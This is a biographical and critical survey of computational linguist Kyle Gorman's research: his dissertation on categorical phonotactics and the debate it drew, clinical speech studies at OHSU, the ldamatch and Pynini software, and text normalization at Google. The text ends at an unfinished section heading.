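# Kyle Gorman: a computational linguist's career from Penn to the CUNY Graduate Center

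## Career in outline and the doctoral work at Penn on possible words

Kyle Gorman is an American computational linguist who works on the sound systems of languages, word structure, and software that processes text for speech technology. Gorman is the principal author of Pynini, a Python library for writing grammars as finite-state networks, and wrote the textbook *Finite-State Text Processing* (2021) with Richard Sproat.

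Gorman received a PhD in linguistics from the University of Pennsylvania in 2013. By June of that year they were using an address at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) in Portland. Gorman's Google biography, *Kyle Gorman*, lists two posts there, postdoctoral researcher and assistant professor, both at the Center for Spoken Language Understanding, where Gorman worked on clinical speech. *Kyle Gorman*, an author page from the technical publisher O'Reilly, dates the move to Google to 2015. Gorman is now a software engineer at Google Research and an associate professor of linguistics at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY), where they also direct the master's program in computational linguistics. The Google biography still gives their earlier CUNY rank of assistant professor.

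Phonology is the study of which differences between sounds matter in a language, which sounds can stand next to each other, and how a sound changes with context. Computational linguists build working models of language, sometimes for products and sometimes to test whether a theory does what its authors think it does. Gorman's doctoral work belongs to both fields. In *Generative Phonotactics*, Gorman (2013) took a question from phonology and tried to settle it partly by comparing models with people's judgments.

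Charles Yang, Stephen R. Anderson, Eugene Buckley, Mark Liberman and Rolf Noyer directed the dissertation. Gorman's announcement to the LINGUIST List, a linguistics mailing list, lists Yang first but does not identify any one of them as the adviser. Gorman had already co-authored a 2007 paper with Liberman on how listeners perceive disfluent speech, and later co-authored work with Yang.

### Brick, blick and bnick

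In 1965 Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle pointed out that English speakers know that some nonexistent words are possible and others are not. *Brick* is an English word, and speakers feel that *blick* could be one but *bnick* could not. Phonotactics is what speakers know about which sound sequences could be words of their language, and a form's wellformedness is how acceptable they find it as a possible word.

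How people come to know this is harder to explain than it looks. Nobody tells a child that *bnick* is bad. The child hears only words that exist, and many rules fit those words. Hayes and Wilson (2008), in *A Maximum Entropy Model of Phonotactics and Phonotactic Learning*, repeat an example from Chomsky and Halle. A rule that allows only *r* between an initial *b* and *-ick* excludes both *bnick* and *blick*. A rule that allows only *l* or *r* between an initial stop consonant and a vowel excludes *bnick* but allows *blick*. Both rules fit everything the child has heard, but speakers behave as though they had learned the second.

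Hayes and Wilson's solution is the view that Gorman set out to refute. Their grammar is a list of constraints, each a ban on some configuration of sounds, and each constraint has a numerical weight. To score a word x, multiply each weight by the number of times the word breaks that constraint, and add up the results:

h(x) = w₁C₁(x) + w₂C₂(x) + … + wₙCₙ(x)

The probability of the word is then proportional to e^(−h(x)). In their toy example, a constraint against initial vowels has weight 3 and a constraint against final consonants has weight 2. A consonant followed by a vowel breaks neither constraint, so its score is 0 and e^(−h(x)) is 1.00. Adding a final consonant raises the score to 2 and lowers the value to 0.14. A vowel alone scores 3, which gives 0.05. The learning program finds its own constraints, then sets their weights to make the observed vocabulary as probable as possible. On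 this account, a word's wellformedness is its probability, so wellformedness comes in degrees.

The main evidence that acceptability comes in degrees is that people report it that way. Hayes and Wilson observe that every experiment that let participants rate words on a scale has found graded intuitions. Coleman and Pierrehumbert (1997), in *Stochastic phonological grammars and acceptability*, found them without a scale. Six listeners heard nonsense words and pressed one button for possible and another for impossible, and each word's score was the number of votes against it. Albright's 2007 draft, *Gradient phonological acceptability as a grammatical effect*, concludes that probabilistic models may account for most graded judgments. *Phonotactic Complexity and its Trade-offs* (2020), which compares the sound patterns of many languages, treats gradience as the commonly held view, and Gorman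 was and remains in the minority.

### Graded ratings without graded knowledge

Gorman begins the answer in chapter 2 of the dissertation by arguing that intermediate ratings are no evidence about whether the underlying categories are graded, because people give such ratings either way. In 1983 Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found that people give graded ratings even when asked about odd and even numbers, though no one thinks a number can be somewhat odd.

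Pooled votes have the same problem. Suppose six listeners each either accept or reject a word, and two of them reject it because they misheard a cluster. The word then ranks in the middle, although no listener judged it to be intermediate. Kahng and Durvasula (2023) later found evidence of this effect, tracing part of the variability in Korean speakers' judgments to misperception of certain consonant clusters.

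This shows only that the usual inference is a bad one. If graded models predicted the ratings and a categorical model could not, that would still count heavily against Gorman's view, so chapter 2 also compares the two kinds of model. Gorman built what the abstract calls a "primitive" categorical model, which looks at the parts of a syllable and uses no weights or probabilities. *Marginal Sequences & Phonotactic Learning* (Payne 2024) illustrates the idea: if *can* and *dab* are words, then *c* is a legal beginning and *ab* a legal ending, so *cab* is a possible word.

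The judgments used to compare the models came from Albright and Hayes (2003) and from Robert Scholes, who in 1966 asked 33 seventh-graders whether made-up words were likely to be usable as English words. Gorman favored rank correlations, which compare only how the words rank, because the step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. The categorical model predicted the judgments as accurately as the best gradient models of the time.

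A further test provides stronger evidence against the gradient view. Any decent gradient model gives *blick* a high score and *bnick* a low one, but a categorical model also distinguishes them. If speakers have graded knowledge, the gradient scores should still predict ratings after controlling for categorical effects. Gorman reports that with this control, the scores are largely uncorrelated with wellformedness.

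There are two reasons for caution here. Hayes and Wilson cite experiments by Frisch and colleagues and by Bailey and Hahn in which people did distinguish among words that break no rule but contain rare sequences, whereas Gorman found little evidence of this. Scholes's results are also hard to reconcile with a model that accepts any word whose parts all occur somewhere in English. Of the 33 children, 31 accepted *blung*, 13 accepted *mlung* and 7 accepted *sfeed*. English has *sf* in *sphere* but no word that begins with *ml*, so the model, taken literally, would accept *sfeed* and reject *mlung*, yet more children accepted *mlung*. A categorical theory needs a way to decide that a word like *sphere* is an exception from which learners don't generalize.

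### Turkish vowels and English gaps

Chapter 3 covers vowel harmony in Turkish, which has many exceptions. A vowel agrees with the vowel before it in backness, meaning whether the tongue is toward the front or the back of the mouth, and a high vowel also agrees in rounding of the lips. Suffixes change to match, so the plural of *kedi* "cat" is *kediler*, while the plural of *kuş* "bird" is *kuşlar*. This is a phonological alternation, a regular change in a word part's sound between contexts. Inside roots, harmony is only a tendency. *Silah* "weapon" has a front vowel followed by a back one, and loanwords often break harmony.

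Gorman argues that in Turkish, sound patterns with many exceptions still have a robust effect on how speakers judge made-up words, while statistically reliable patterns may go unlearned if they do not derive from an alternation. This conflicts with the idea that people learn phonotactics by tracking statistics, which predicts that they learn more reliable patterns better. Vowel harmony, for example, has many exceptions, but speakers still know it. In an experiment that Karl Zimmer published in 1969, 19 of 23 Turkish speakers chose the harmonic *temez* as more like Turkish, and 3 chose *temaz*. On Gorman's account, speakers learn harmony from the suffixes they use whenever they form a plural, regardless of whether the vowels within roots harmonize.

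Other researchers' work supports parts of this. *The Surfeit of the Stimulus*, by Becker, Ketrez and Nevins, examines Turkish nouns whose final stop changes its voicing before certain suffixes. In the existing vocabulary, where in the mouth the stop is made, the length of the word and the quality of the preceding vowel all predict how often this happens. Speakers given new words used place and length but ignored the vowel. So speakers can fail to learn a real statistical regularity in their vocabulary. But all three regularities concerned the same alternation, so whether a pattern derives from an alternation cannot explain why speakers learned two of them and missed the third.

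Chong (2021), in *The Effect of Phonotactics on Alternation Learning*, taught English speakers artificial languages in which suffixes always obeyed vowel harmony but stems did so to varying degrees. People learned the alternation best when the stems were harmonic too. This confirms that knowledge of phonotactics and knowledge of alternations are closely tied, but here phonotactics helped people learn alternations, and Gorman's argument requires the influence to be mainly in the other direction. Learners who used the stems to work out the suffixes had presumably already noticed something about the stems.

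In chapter 4 Gorman applies the same reasoning to consonant clusters in the middle of English words. Analyses of these clusters usually start from the syllable. Pierrehumbert (1994) explains in *Syllable structure and word structure* that if syllables account for which consonants can go together, the clusters inside a word should be all the combinations of a legal syllable ending and a legal syllable beginning. Many of those combinations never occur. Linguists had proposed static constraints to account for the gaps. These are bans that describe the vocabulary but don't cause any sound to change.

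Gorman finds those constraints statistically unsound. The gaps that hold up are the ones that alternations enforce. An example of an alternation is the prefix in *intolerant* and *impossible*, whose *n* becomes *m* before *p*. Gorman attributes the remaining gaps to the size of the vocabulary. If an ending and a beginning each appear in one medial cluster out of a hundred, chance alone predicts the pair once in ten thousand clusters, so a speaker could easily know no word that contains it. The gap would then need no explanation, and there would be nothing for the speaker to have learned. Gorman uses probability to check whether a gap is real, without suggesting that speakers know the probabilities.

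In a short closing chapter, Gorman relates the findings to the order in which children acquire these patterns. In 2014 he published a version of the program as "A program for phonotactic theory".

### Replies and later models

The fullest published reply came twelve years after the dissertation. Mayer (2025), in *Reconciling categorical and gradient models of phonotactics*, quotes Gorman's claim that "simple baselines better account for gradient well-formedness judgements than current computational models". The dissertation's abstract claims only equal accuracy. Mayer then criticizes the comparisons behind this claim and later ones like it. They use few datasets, nearly all of them about consonant clusters. They also define "categorical" inconsistently, since some count how many constraints a word breaks, which reintroduces degrees of well-formedness. Finally, the gradient model is usually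 Hayes and Wilson's program, which has to discover its constraints, while researchers typically supply the constraints for the categorical models. If the program performs worse, the cause may be how it discovers constraints rather than its gradience. This last objection seems the most serious for Gorman's English result.

To remedy this, Mayer ran a new experiment on Turkish vowels. It used 576 made-up words, nine for each of the 64 possible pairs of the eight Turkish vowels. Eighty-five native speakers heard and read the words and gave 16,320 ratings on an unnumbered slider. Five models then scored every word using only its vowels, and Mayer correlated the scores with the average ratings.

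| Model | What it assigns to a pair of vowels | Pearson r | Kendall τ | Spearman ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | how likely the later vowel is, given the earlier one | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Threshold | legal if that probability is above the 40th percentile, otherwise illegal | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Harmony, counted | number of harmony constraints broken | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
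| Harmony, yes or no (based on Gorman) | legal if it breaks neither constraint | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Exception filtering | legal or illegal, after a statistical procedure removes exceptions | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The probability model accounts for about 29 percent of the variance in the average ratings, and the harmony model based on Gorman for about 14 percent. Some of this gap is expected, because a score with only two values cannot track ratings spread along a scale. But the threshold model also has only two values, and it does clearly better than the harmony model and even slightly better than the probability model on Kendall's τ. The threshold model's success gives Gorman little support, however. Mayer derived the model from the probabilities and chose the 40th percentile because it fit these data best, so a learner would have to track the statistics and then discard most of them.

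Gorman could argue that the extra predictive power comes from outside the grammar, for instance from a made-up word's resemblance to words the speaker knows. Mayer's models don't include that resemblance, so the experiment does not rule this out. Bruce Hayes had already objected to this kind of argument in 2000, saying that whatever machinery one puts outside the grammar to explain the degrees will look startlingly like the grammar. In Turkish the ratings do follow harmony, the same principle that governs the suffixes. On the present evidence, the claim that gradient models add nothing looks too strong, at least for Turkish vowels, but the warning against inferring graded knowledge from graded ratings still stands.

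Chapter 3 holds up better in this exchange. All the Turkish vowel pairs occur somewhere in the dictionary Mayer used, so a model that accepts whatever occurs, like Gorman's for English, would accept every word and predict nothing. Learners need some evidence of which pairs to discount, and alternations could plausibly provide it. Mayer, who thanks Gorman for feedback, also thinks that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. All of the models assign a value to each pair of neighboring vowels and combine those values. They differ in whether the values are yes or no, whole numbers or probabilities. Harmony is nearly absolute when speakers choose a suffix but only a preference when they rate new words, and one set of constraints could account for both.

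Newer work favors Gorman's side on whether learning requires statistics at all. *Phonotactic Learning with Structure, Not Statistics* (2026), by researchers at Stony Brook and San Jose State, challenges Wilson and Gallagher's 2018 claim that it does. Using the same data and case study, the researchers ran a learner that uses phonological features but no statistics, and it did as well as the maximum entropy learner. This shows that learning without statistics is possible, but not which method people use.

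Gorman returned to the subject in 2025, teaching a week-long course, *Theories of phonotactics*, at the EGG summer school in generative grammar. In the course description, Gorman writes that English speakers, "it is said", know that *blick* is possible, and asks whether this knowledge concerns the stored or the pronounced forms of words, what role phonological processes play, and whether similarity to existing words influences judgments. The dissertation gave firm answers to some of these questions, but they are open questions in the description. Gorman does not ask there whether the knowledge itself is graded, although the Thursday readings include both Hayes and Wilson and chapter 2 of the dissertation, with the Zimmer experiment among the supplementary readings.

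### Tools and statistics

The most practical product of Gorman's Penn years was Prosodylab-Aligner, which he released with Jonathan Howell and Michael Wagner in 2011. The three designed it for speech recorded in the laboratory. The program does forced alignment, which means it uses a transcript to find where each word and sound in a recording begins and ends. Phoneticians need these boundaries to take measurements, and marking them by hand is slow.

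Gorman also worked on the statistics of sociolinguistics, the study of how speech varies with social position. The University of Pennsylvania's repository page *Gorman, Kyle* has the abstracts of two papers, from 2009 and 2010, that reanalyze William Labov's Philadelphia data. The 2010 paper concerns negative concord, as in "I didn't see nothing". Labov had related its use to several measures of social and economic standing, which tend to rise and fall together. If better-educated people also have better-paid jobs, it is hard to tell from an ordinary regression which of the two matters, and the effect of one can be misattributed to the other. Each person also contributes many sentences, so a few unusual speakers can create the appearance of a social pattern.

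Gorman dealt with the overlap by residualizing the predictors, keeping only the part of each that the others do not explain, and gave each speaker a separate baseline. In the new model, all four socioeconomic measures helped predict negative concord. Gorman concluded that overlap and differences between individuals had biased the earlier interpretation. Gorman also used the speakers' baselines to identify the emerging leaders of linguistic change.

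## Clinical speech and language research at Oregon Health & Science University

The Center for Spoken Language Understanding was a research and doctoral unit in OHSU's School of Medicine. Gorman held both OHSU posts there between 2013 and 2015, and several of the resulting papers came out after the move to Google. In much of its clinical work, the center tried to count, by computer where possible, what clinicians otherwise notice by ear or score by hand.

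Jan van Santen, who also held a post in pediatrics, co-wrote most of the papers below. Alison Presmanes Hill, also in pediatrics, worked on the autism studies. Géza Kiss and Gorman wrote software for choosing comparable groups of research subjects. Gerasimos Fergadiotis, at nearby Portland State University, studied aphasia, the loss of language ability after brain damage. Steven Bedrick, an assistant professor at the center, lists automated neuropsychological assessment as a research area in *User:Stevenbedrick*, his profile on a wiki for computational linguists. He later wrote with Gorman about standard splits.

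### Uh and um

People say *uh* and *um* when they have trouble planning what comes next. Adults tend to say *um* at the start of a phrase and before longer delays, and *uh* in the middle of a phrase and before shorter ones. Both also signal to a listener that the speaker is still talking or needs help. Autism affects this kind of conversational exchange, so researchers at the center suspected that autistic children would use fillers differently.

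In *Uh and um in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders or Language Impairment* (2016), Gorman, Olson and colleagues compared 110 children aged 4 to 8 from the Portland area. Fifty were autistic, 43 were developing typically, and 17 had specific language impairment (SLI), which means delayed or impaired language without another developmental or sensory condition. Half of the autistic children also met the study's criterion for language impairment. Without the SLI group, the researchers could not have told whether a difference came from autism or from the language problems that often accompany it.

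Each child took the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, a session in which an examiner plays and talks with the child and asks the child to describe a picture and tell a story from a book. Transcribers who did not know the diagnoses wrote down the speech, which contained 1,261 *uh*s and 2,523 *um*s. Two other transcribers checked a sample. When they and the original transcribers both heard a filler, one agreed with the original on which filler it was in 95 percent of cases and the other in 91 percent.

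Gorman and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of diagnosis with age, IQ and average length of utterance held constant, rather than dropping children to make the groups alike. The autistic and SLI groups were already close on verbal IQ and utterance length, but the typical children differed from both. Their full-scale IQ averaged 119, compared with 98 for the autistic children and 88 for those with SLI. The comparison with typical children therefore depends heavily on the statistical adjustment.

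The groups used *uh* at similar rates, but *um* made up about 40 percent of the autistic children's fillers and more than 70 percent of the fillers in each of the other groups. In the regression, the estimated odds that a filler was *um* were nearly four times as high for a typical child as for an autistic one. The activity mattered almost as much as the diagnosis, since children said *um* more than twice as often in conversation as in storytelling. Studies comparing filler use between groups therefore need to give each group the same task.

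Gorman and colleagues suggest that filler use, along with other observations, could help clinicians tell autism from SLI, which is notoriously difficult. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's discussion implies. The discussion treats the difference between autistic children and those with SLI as statistically significant, but in the follow-up tests only the difference between autistic and typical children was. With only 17 children in the SLI group, a real difference could have missed the threshold, but the study also had the least power for the comparison that matters most for diagnosis. The researchers had also excluded children with SLI who scored in the autistic range on both screening tests, the group a clinician would most want help with. They did not test how many children a cutoff on *um* would classify correctly.

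The basic difference has held up fairly well in other samples of children, which matters because the center's researchers had first seen it in a subset of the same children. Language Log's *More about UM/UH on the Autism Spectrum* (2016) reported 61 percent *um* for autistic children and 82 percent for the comparison group in an independent Philadelphia sample. In *“Um” and “Uh” Usage Patterns in Children with Autism*, Lawley, Bedrick and colleagues (2022) studied 182 children aged 4 to 15 and again found fewer *um*s in the autistic group, after controlling for age, sex and IQ.

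Sex complicates the comparison, because only 5 of the 50 autistic children in the 2016 study were girls, against 12 of the 43 typical children, and some evidence suggests that women say *um* more than men. In *Linguistic camouflage in girls with autism spectrum disorder*, *um* made up 75 percent of autistic girls' fillers and 56 percent of autistic boys', compared with 85 and 78 percent for typical girls and boys. The autistic girls did not differ significantly from typical girls, though the typical sample was small. A clinician who treated a low rate of *um* as a sign of autism might miss autistic girls in particular.

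Later research has supported the finding better than the explanation for it. Gorman and colleagues thought the low rate of *um* reflected the social side of language, because it was unrelated to vocabulary and grammar scores within the autistic group. Lawley and colleagues found that structural language scores predicted *um* use among autistic children, while social and pragmatic scores did not. They suggest that the children may have trouble planning or producing speech. Even in the 2016 data, the link between *um* use and parents' ratings of social communication did not reach statistical significance in the autistic group. The pattern may not last into adulthood. Wehrle, Grice and Vogeley (2023), in *Filled Pauses Produced by Autistic Adults Differ in Prosodic Realisation*, found that autistic adults used the same fillers as other adults and just as often, but with different intonation.

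### Matching groups with ldamatch

When groups differ in IQ, researchers can adjust for it in a regression or drop subjects until the groups are alike. They often drop subjects by pairing each patient with a similar control, but they can also match whole groups, so that the averages or distributions agree even though no two individuals do. Gorman and Kiss wrote ldamatch, an R package that automates this group matching. It first appeared in August 2015, according to the package history at R Observatory, and Gorman still maintained it when he and Kiss released version 1.0.3 in April 2024 (Gorman and Kiss, 2024).

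Suppose four autistic children have IQs of 70, 95, 100 and 105, and four typical children have IQs of 95, 100, 105 and 130. The averages are 92.5 and 107.5. Dropping the child with 70 raises the first average to 100, and dropping the child with 130 lowers the second to 100, so six of the eight children remain. In practice the averages need not be equal. The researcher chooses statistical tests and a threshold for each, often a p-value of 0.2, and the program removes subjects until every test clears its threshold. It tracks progress with

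r = min(p₁/α₁, …, pₜ/αₜ)

where each p is a test's current p-value and each α is its threshold. If age has a p-value of 0.05 and IQ has one of 0.4, and both thresholds are 0.2, then r is 0.25. Age is holding up the match, and the program looks for the removal that raises r most. It stops when r reaches 1.

With eight children, one could work out by hand whom to keep so that the groups match. With two groups of 20, there are 2⁴⁰ ways to choose, about 1.1 trillion. In *Group-matching algorithms for subjects and items*, Kiss, Gorman and van Santen (2021) calculate that a computer checking a thousand of these per second would need over 34 years. But if a quick method finds a match by removing five children, the computer has to check only the ways of removing five or fewer, which takes about 13 minutes.

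The quick method removes one subject at a time, always the one whose removal helps most. It can get stuck when a group has an extreme value at each end, because removing either one alone makes the balance worse. Other versions therefore look two or three removals ahead. On the center's pool of 113 children, with the stricter of two sets of criteria, the one-step method dropped 27 children and a two-step lookahead dropped 19. A three-step lookahead took more than 200 hours and also dropped 19. The best of 1,000 random attempts dropped 59.

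Kiss and colleagues discuss an objection to matching by Jarrold and Brock, who argued in 2004 that matching autistic children to others on IQ may leave only the autistic children with high IQs, who do not represent the rest. Autism might also affect IQ, in which case matching on IQ could remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. And a p-value above 0.2 doesn't show that two groups are the same. Tests on smaller groups are less likely to detect a difference, so dropping subjects can raise the p-value even when the underlying difference hasn't changed much. Kiss and colleagues partly concede this, and suggest that future work estimate directly how likely the groups are to be practically equivalent.

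### Repetitions, revisions and false starts

*Quantitative analysis of disfluency in children with autism spectrum disorder* (MacFarlane, Gorman and colleagues, 2017) extended the filler study to other kinds of disfluency. It drew on the same pool of children and the same kind of diagnostic session, so its results are not an independent replication. Of the initial 115 children, 97 remained after matching with ldamatch: 47 autistic, 18 with SLI and 32 typical.

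The researchers matched autistic children without language impairment to typical children on IQ, and autistic children with language impairment to those with SLI. They then pooled the two autistic subgroups for the main comparison, which made the matching less effective. The pooled group matched the others on age, but its full-scale IQ averaged 98, compared with 118 for the typical children. The regressions included verbal IQ as a covariate, much as they had included IQ in 2016.

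Earlier researchers had defined disfluencies so differently that it was hard to compare their results. MacFarlane and colleagues proposed four types. In a repetition, the speaker says the same thing again ("my, my dog"). In a revision, the speaker changes it ("my dog, my cat is nice"). In a false start, the speaker abandons a phrase without repairing it. Fillers include *uh*, *um*, *like* and *I mean*. A person marked the disfluent words and their repairs, and a program then assigned the type. When a second person marked a sample, the program assigned the same type 91 percent of the time.

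Repetitions, revisions and false starts made up 72 percent of the autistic children's disfluencies and 51 percent of the typical children's, a significant difference. The relative proportions of these three types did not differ between the groups.

| Group | Fillers per child | Other disfluencies per child | Others as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 27 | 68 | 72% |
| SLI | 33 | 54 | 62% |
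| Typical | 58 | 60 | 51% |

These averages ignore how much each child talked, but they suggest that the autistic children stood out mainly for using few fillers, which fits the 2016 result. The SLI group fits less well, because its share of *um* resembled that of typical children in 2016, whereas here the group falls between the other two and does not differ significantly from either. The measures differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but the SLI result here gives little support to the idea that filler use separates autism from SLI. MacFarlane and colleagues call their findings on this point somewhat inconclusive.

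They also looked at whether children flagged a correction with a filler, as in "the cat, um, dog". Typical children did so for 41 percent of their repetitions, revisions and false starts, and autistic children for 29 percent. The abstract presents this difference as a finding, but the direct comparison of the two groups had a p-value of 0.085. The difference would be interesting if real, since unflagged corrections may make a speaker harder to follow.

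### Wrong words in aphasia

People with aphasia often produce a different word from the one they intended, or something that is not a word. Clinicians call these errors paraphasias. They show a picture, ask for its name and classify each wrong answer, because the mix of errors helps characterize the impairment. This is slow, and experts disagree about hard cases, such as whether *hose* and *rope* are related in meaning.

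In *Algorithmic classification of five characteristic types of paraphasias*, Fergadiotis, Gorman and Bedrick (2016) automated the classification using three decisions and tested the method on 7,111 errors that people had already scored.

1. Is the response a real word? The program looks it up in a list of word frequencies from film and television subtitles. If it isn't there, the error is neologistic.
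2. Does the word sound like the target? *Mat* for *cat* does.
3. Is it related in meaning? Here the program used word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the company the word keeps in text, so that related words get similar numbers.

A real word that is similar to the intended word only in sound is a formal error, and one related only in meaning, such as *cat* for *dog*, is a semantic error. A word related in both ways, such as *rat* for *cat*, is a mixed error, and one related in neither, such as *skis* for *zipper*, is an unrelated error.

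The program's first decision agreed with the human scores more than 97 percent of the time, the second about 91 percent, and the third between 86 and 90 percent. The program sorts a real-word error correctly only if all three decisions are right, so it was slightly less accurate overall than these figures suggest. The human scores are also imperfect. *Target word prediction and paraphasia classification in spoken discourse* (Adams, Bedrick and colleagues, 2017) cites a reliability of 0.76 for experts on this task, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reliability on this scale is not percent accuracy, so the figure doesn't show that the program beat the experts.

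In the 2017 paper, Gorman and his coauthors moved from studying errors in picture naming to studying errors in storytelling. These are much harder to classify because nobody knows for certain which word the speaker intended. They used about 1,000 sentences, each with a single error, from 385 people retelling *Cinderella*, and considered only errors that were nonwords. The task was to distinguish distorted versions of real words, such as a mispronounced *dinosaur*, from inventions with no recognizable source.

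The program listed dictionary words that sounded similar to the error, put each one into the sentence, and used a language model to estimate how probable the resulting sentence was. If a similar-sounding word fitted the sentence well, the error was probably a distortion of that word. A classifier trained on these patterns was right 68 percent of the time, while always guessing the more common type of error would have been right 51 percent of the time. The better of two language models ranked the intended word first for 52 percent of the distortions and 35 percent of the inventions.

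Those scores are now of historical interest, but the research continued at OHSU and Portland State. McKinney-Bock and Bedrick (2019) tuned the meaning step, and Salem, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Refining Semantic Similarity of Paraphasias Using a Contextual Language Model*, replaced word2vec with BERT, a neural model that better handles words with several meanings. Casilio, Fergadiotis and colleagues, in *ParAlg*, tested an updated classifier on 11,999 responses. Intended words were still difficult to identify in stories. The language model in *Automating Intended Target Identification for Paraphasias in Discourse*, which used only the surrounding words, found the intended word 50.7 percent of the time.

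### Recognizing African American Vernacular English

Gorman also studied a speech recognition problem unrelated to disorders. Developers usually train recognizers on standard dialects, which makes them less accurate on others. In *Discriminative pronunciation modeling for dialectal speech recognition* (2014), Lehr, Gorman and Shafran tested a broadcast news recognizer on conversations from StoryCorps, an oral history project. Its word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words spoken, was 25.2 percent for speakers of Standard American English and 38.2 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

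Lehr and colleagues compiled AAVE pronunciation rules that linguists had described. One lets a speaker drop the final consonant of *and*, and another turns the first sound of *then* into a *d*. The recognizer produced its 100 best guesses for each utterance. The researchers then found which pronunciation of each guess, including those the rules allowed, best fit the audio. Finally, a learning algorithm weighted words and sound changes to rank better guesses higher.

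This lowered the AAVE error rate by 2.1 percentage points, to 36.1 percent. Weights on words alone accounted for 1.5 points of the improvement and the pronunciation model for the other 0.6. A version with weights only on the standard pronunciations reached 36.2 percent, so adding the specific AAVE changes gained only 0.1 points. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that the added complexity was not particularly useful on these data. The best error rate for Standard American English was 24.4 percent, nearly 12 points lower than for AAVE.

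Izhak Shafran, the third author and Maider Lehr's thesis adviser, was already at Google by then, as were Brian Roark and Richard Sproat. *Discriminative Joint Modeling of Acoustic and Lexical Variations for Spoken Language Processing* (Lehr, 2014) lists Roark and Sproat on the dissertation committee. Gorman joined them at Google the following year.

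## Google: text normalization, Pynini and the book Finite-State Text Processing

By 2016 Gorman was a software engineer in Google's Speech & Language Algorithms group, according to the journal's author note to a paper from that year. Much of Gorman's work there was on text normalization, turning written tokens such as "$50" into the words a speaker would say. Any program that reads text aloud has to do this, and the right words depend on context. The number in "123 pages" is read as *one hundred twenty three*, but an American would start the address "123 King Ave" with *one twenty three*.

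*Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications* (Zhang, Sproat et al. 2019), which Gorman co-wrote, distinguishes two kinds of mistake. If a program reads "45 km" as *forty five kilometer*, the grammar is wrong but the listener still understands the distance. If it says *thirty five kilometers*, the listener hears the wrong distance and has no way to notice. An error of this second kind is called unrecoverable. A system that makes such errors very rarely can still be unusable, because nobody knows when the next one will come.

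Google therefore relied on hand-written grammars. In *Minimally Supervised Number Normalization* (2016), Gorman and Richard Sproat report that Google's speech systems used such grammars for numbers in about 70 languages. A linguist could write some in a day, but others took weeks, and the grammars often contained hard-to-find errors. Sproat, Gorman's most frequent collaborator at Google, had introduced finite-state methods to text normalization at Bell Labs in the 1990s.

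### Transducers, costs and rewrite rules

A weighted finite-state transducer is a network of states and arcs that maps input strings to output strings and gives each mapping a weight. Each arc has an input symbol, an output symbol and a weight. To process a string, the program follows a path of arcs from a start state to a final state. The input symbols along the path spell the string, and the output symbols spell the result. An acceptor is a transducer whose input and output are the same, so it accepts some strings and rejects others.

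There may be several paths for the same input, so the program needs one operation to combine costs along a path and another to combine the totals of alternative paths. A semiring is a set of weights with two such operations, ⊗ and ⊕. Both are associative and have an identity element, the order of the terms doesn't matter for ⊕, and ⊗ distributes over ⊕ as multiplication does over addition. The identity for ⊕ also cancels any path that contains it. In the tropical semiring, ⊗ is ordinary addition and ⊕ takes the minimum:

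cost(x, y) = min (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ), over all paths that turn x into y

Weights add along a path, and the best path is the one with the lowest total. If each weight is the negative logarithm of a probability, this path is also the most probable one.

Composition chains two transducers together. If A turns "$50" into "50 dollars" and B turns "50 dollars" into "fifty dollars", then A ∘ B goes straight from the first to the last. In the tropical semiring its cost is

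(A ∘ B)(x, z) = min [A(x, y) + B(y, z)], over all intermediate strings y

If B is an acceptor, composition works as a filter and keeps only the outputs of A that B accepts.

A rewrite rule replaces one string with another in a given context. Linguists write it as a → b / L __ R, meaning "replace a with b between L and R". The rule that changes *in-* to *im-* in *impossible* is n → m / __ p. In 1996 Mehryar Mohri and Sproat published an efficient way to compile such rules into transducers, so that a grammarian only has to write the rules.

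### What Pynini adds to OpenFst

OpenFst, an open-source C++ library, already had fast algorithms for combining, simplifying and searching transducers, but it offered little help with turning a word list or a set of rules into a transducer. Other tools did that through their own small languages, which users had to learn. A user with a pronunciation dictionary in an unsupported format still had to write a conversion script in an ordinary programming language.

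In *Pynini*, Gorman (2016) put the grammar-building functions into Python instead. Sproat had suggested the idea, and the name honors the Sanskrit grammarian Pāṇini. Users can pass an ordinary string to almost any function, build a dictionary from a list of pairs, and compile a rewrite rule with a single call. Combining transducers leaves many redundant states, and OpenFst's four procedures for removing them have complicated restrictions. Pynini has one command that checks which restrictions apply and simplifies the transducer accordingly.

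Gorman's first demonstration uses a Finnish suffix that follows vowel harmony, much as the Turkish plural does. The program attaches *llA*, where *A* is an undecided vowel. One rule rewrites *A* as *a* if the nearest earlier vowel, ignoring *i* and *e*, is *u*, *o* or *a*. A second rule rewrites any remaining *A* as *ä*. Composing the two rules gives *verolla* from *vero* "tax" and *kädellä* from *käde* "hand".

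Transducers can also run backwards, and the second demonstration uses this. Gorman inverts a transducer that maps letters to the keys of an old mobile phone, so that 4604663 yields every message it could stand for, including GO HOME and GO HOOD. He then composes the result with a language model, which gives each candidate a weight, and the program returns the candidate with the lowest weight.

### A worked example from Tzeltal

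Maxwell (2022), in a review of *Finite-State Text Processing*, tried the weights on Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. Some dialects have merged the sounds written *j* and *h*, but the standard spelling distinguishes them. Maxwell wrote an optional rule that rewrites *j* as *h* with a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each change and 0 for an unchanged *j*, and the dictionary contains two invented words, *jom* and *hom*.

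| Typed form | Dictionary entry | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| jom | jom | none | 0 |
| hom | hom | none | 0 |
| hom | jom | j → h | 1 |

Someone who types *hom* gets *hom* first and *jom* second. If the dictionary had no *hom*, the search would still find *jom*, with a weight of 1. An entry with two *j*s has four acceptable spellings, one with weight 0, two with weight 1 and one with weight 2. When the program generates a spelling instead of looking one up, the path with the lowest weight always gives the standard spelling.

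Maxwell prefers this to the usual method of counting how many letters differ. That method rates *p* and retroflex *t* as equally likely misspellings of an Indic dental *t*, although English speakers constantly confuse the two kinds of *t* and would hardly ever write *p*.

### The textbook and its reviewers

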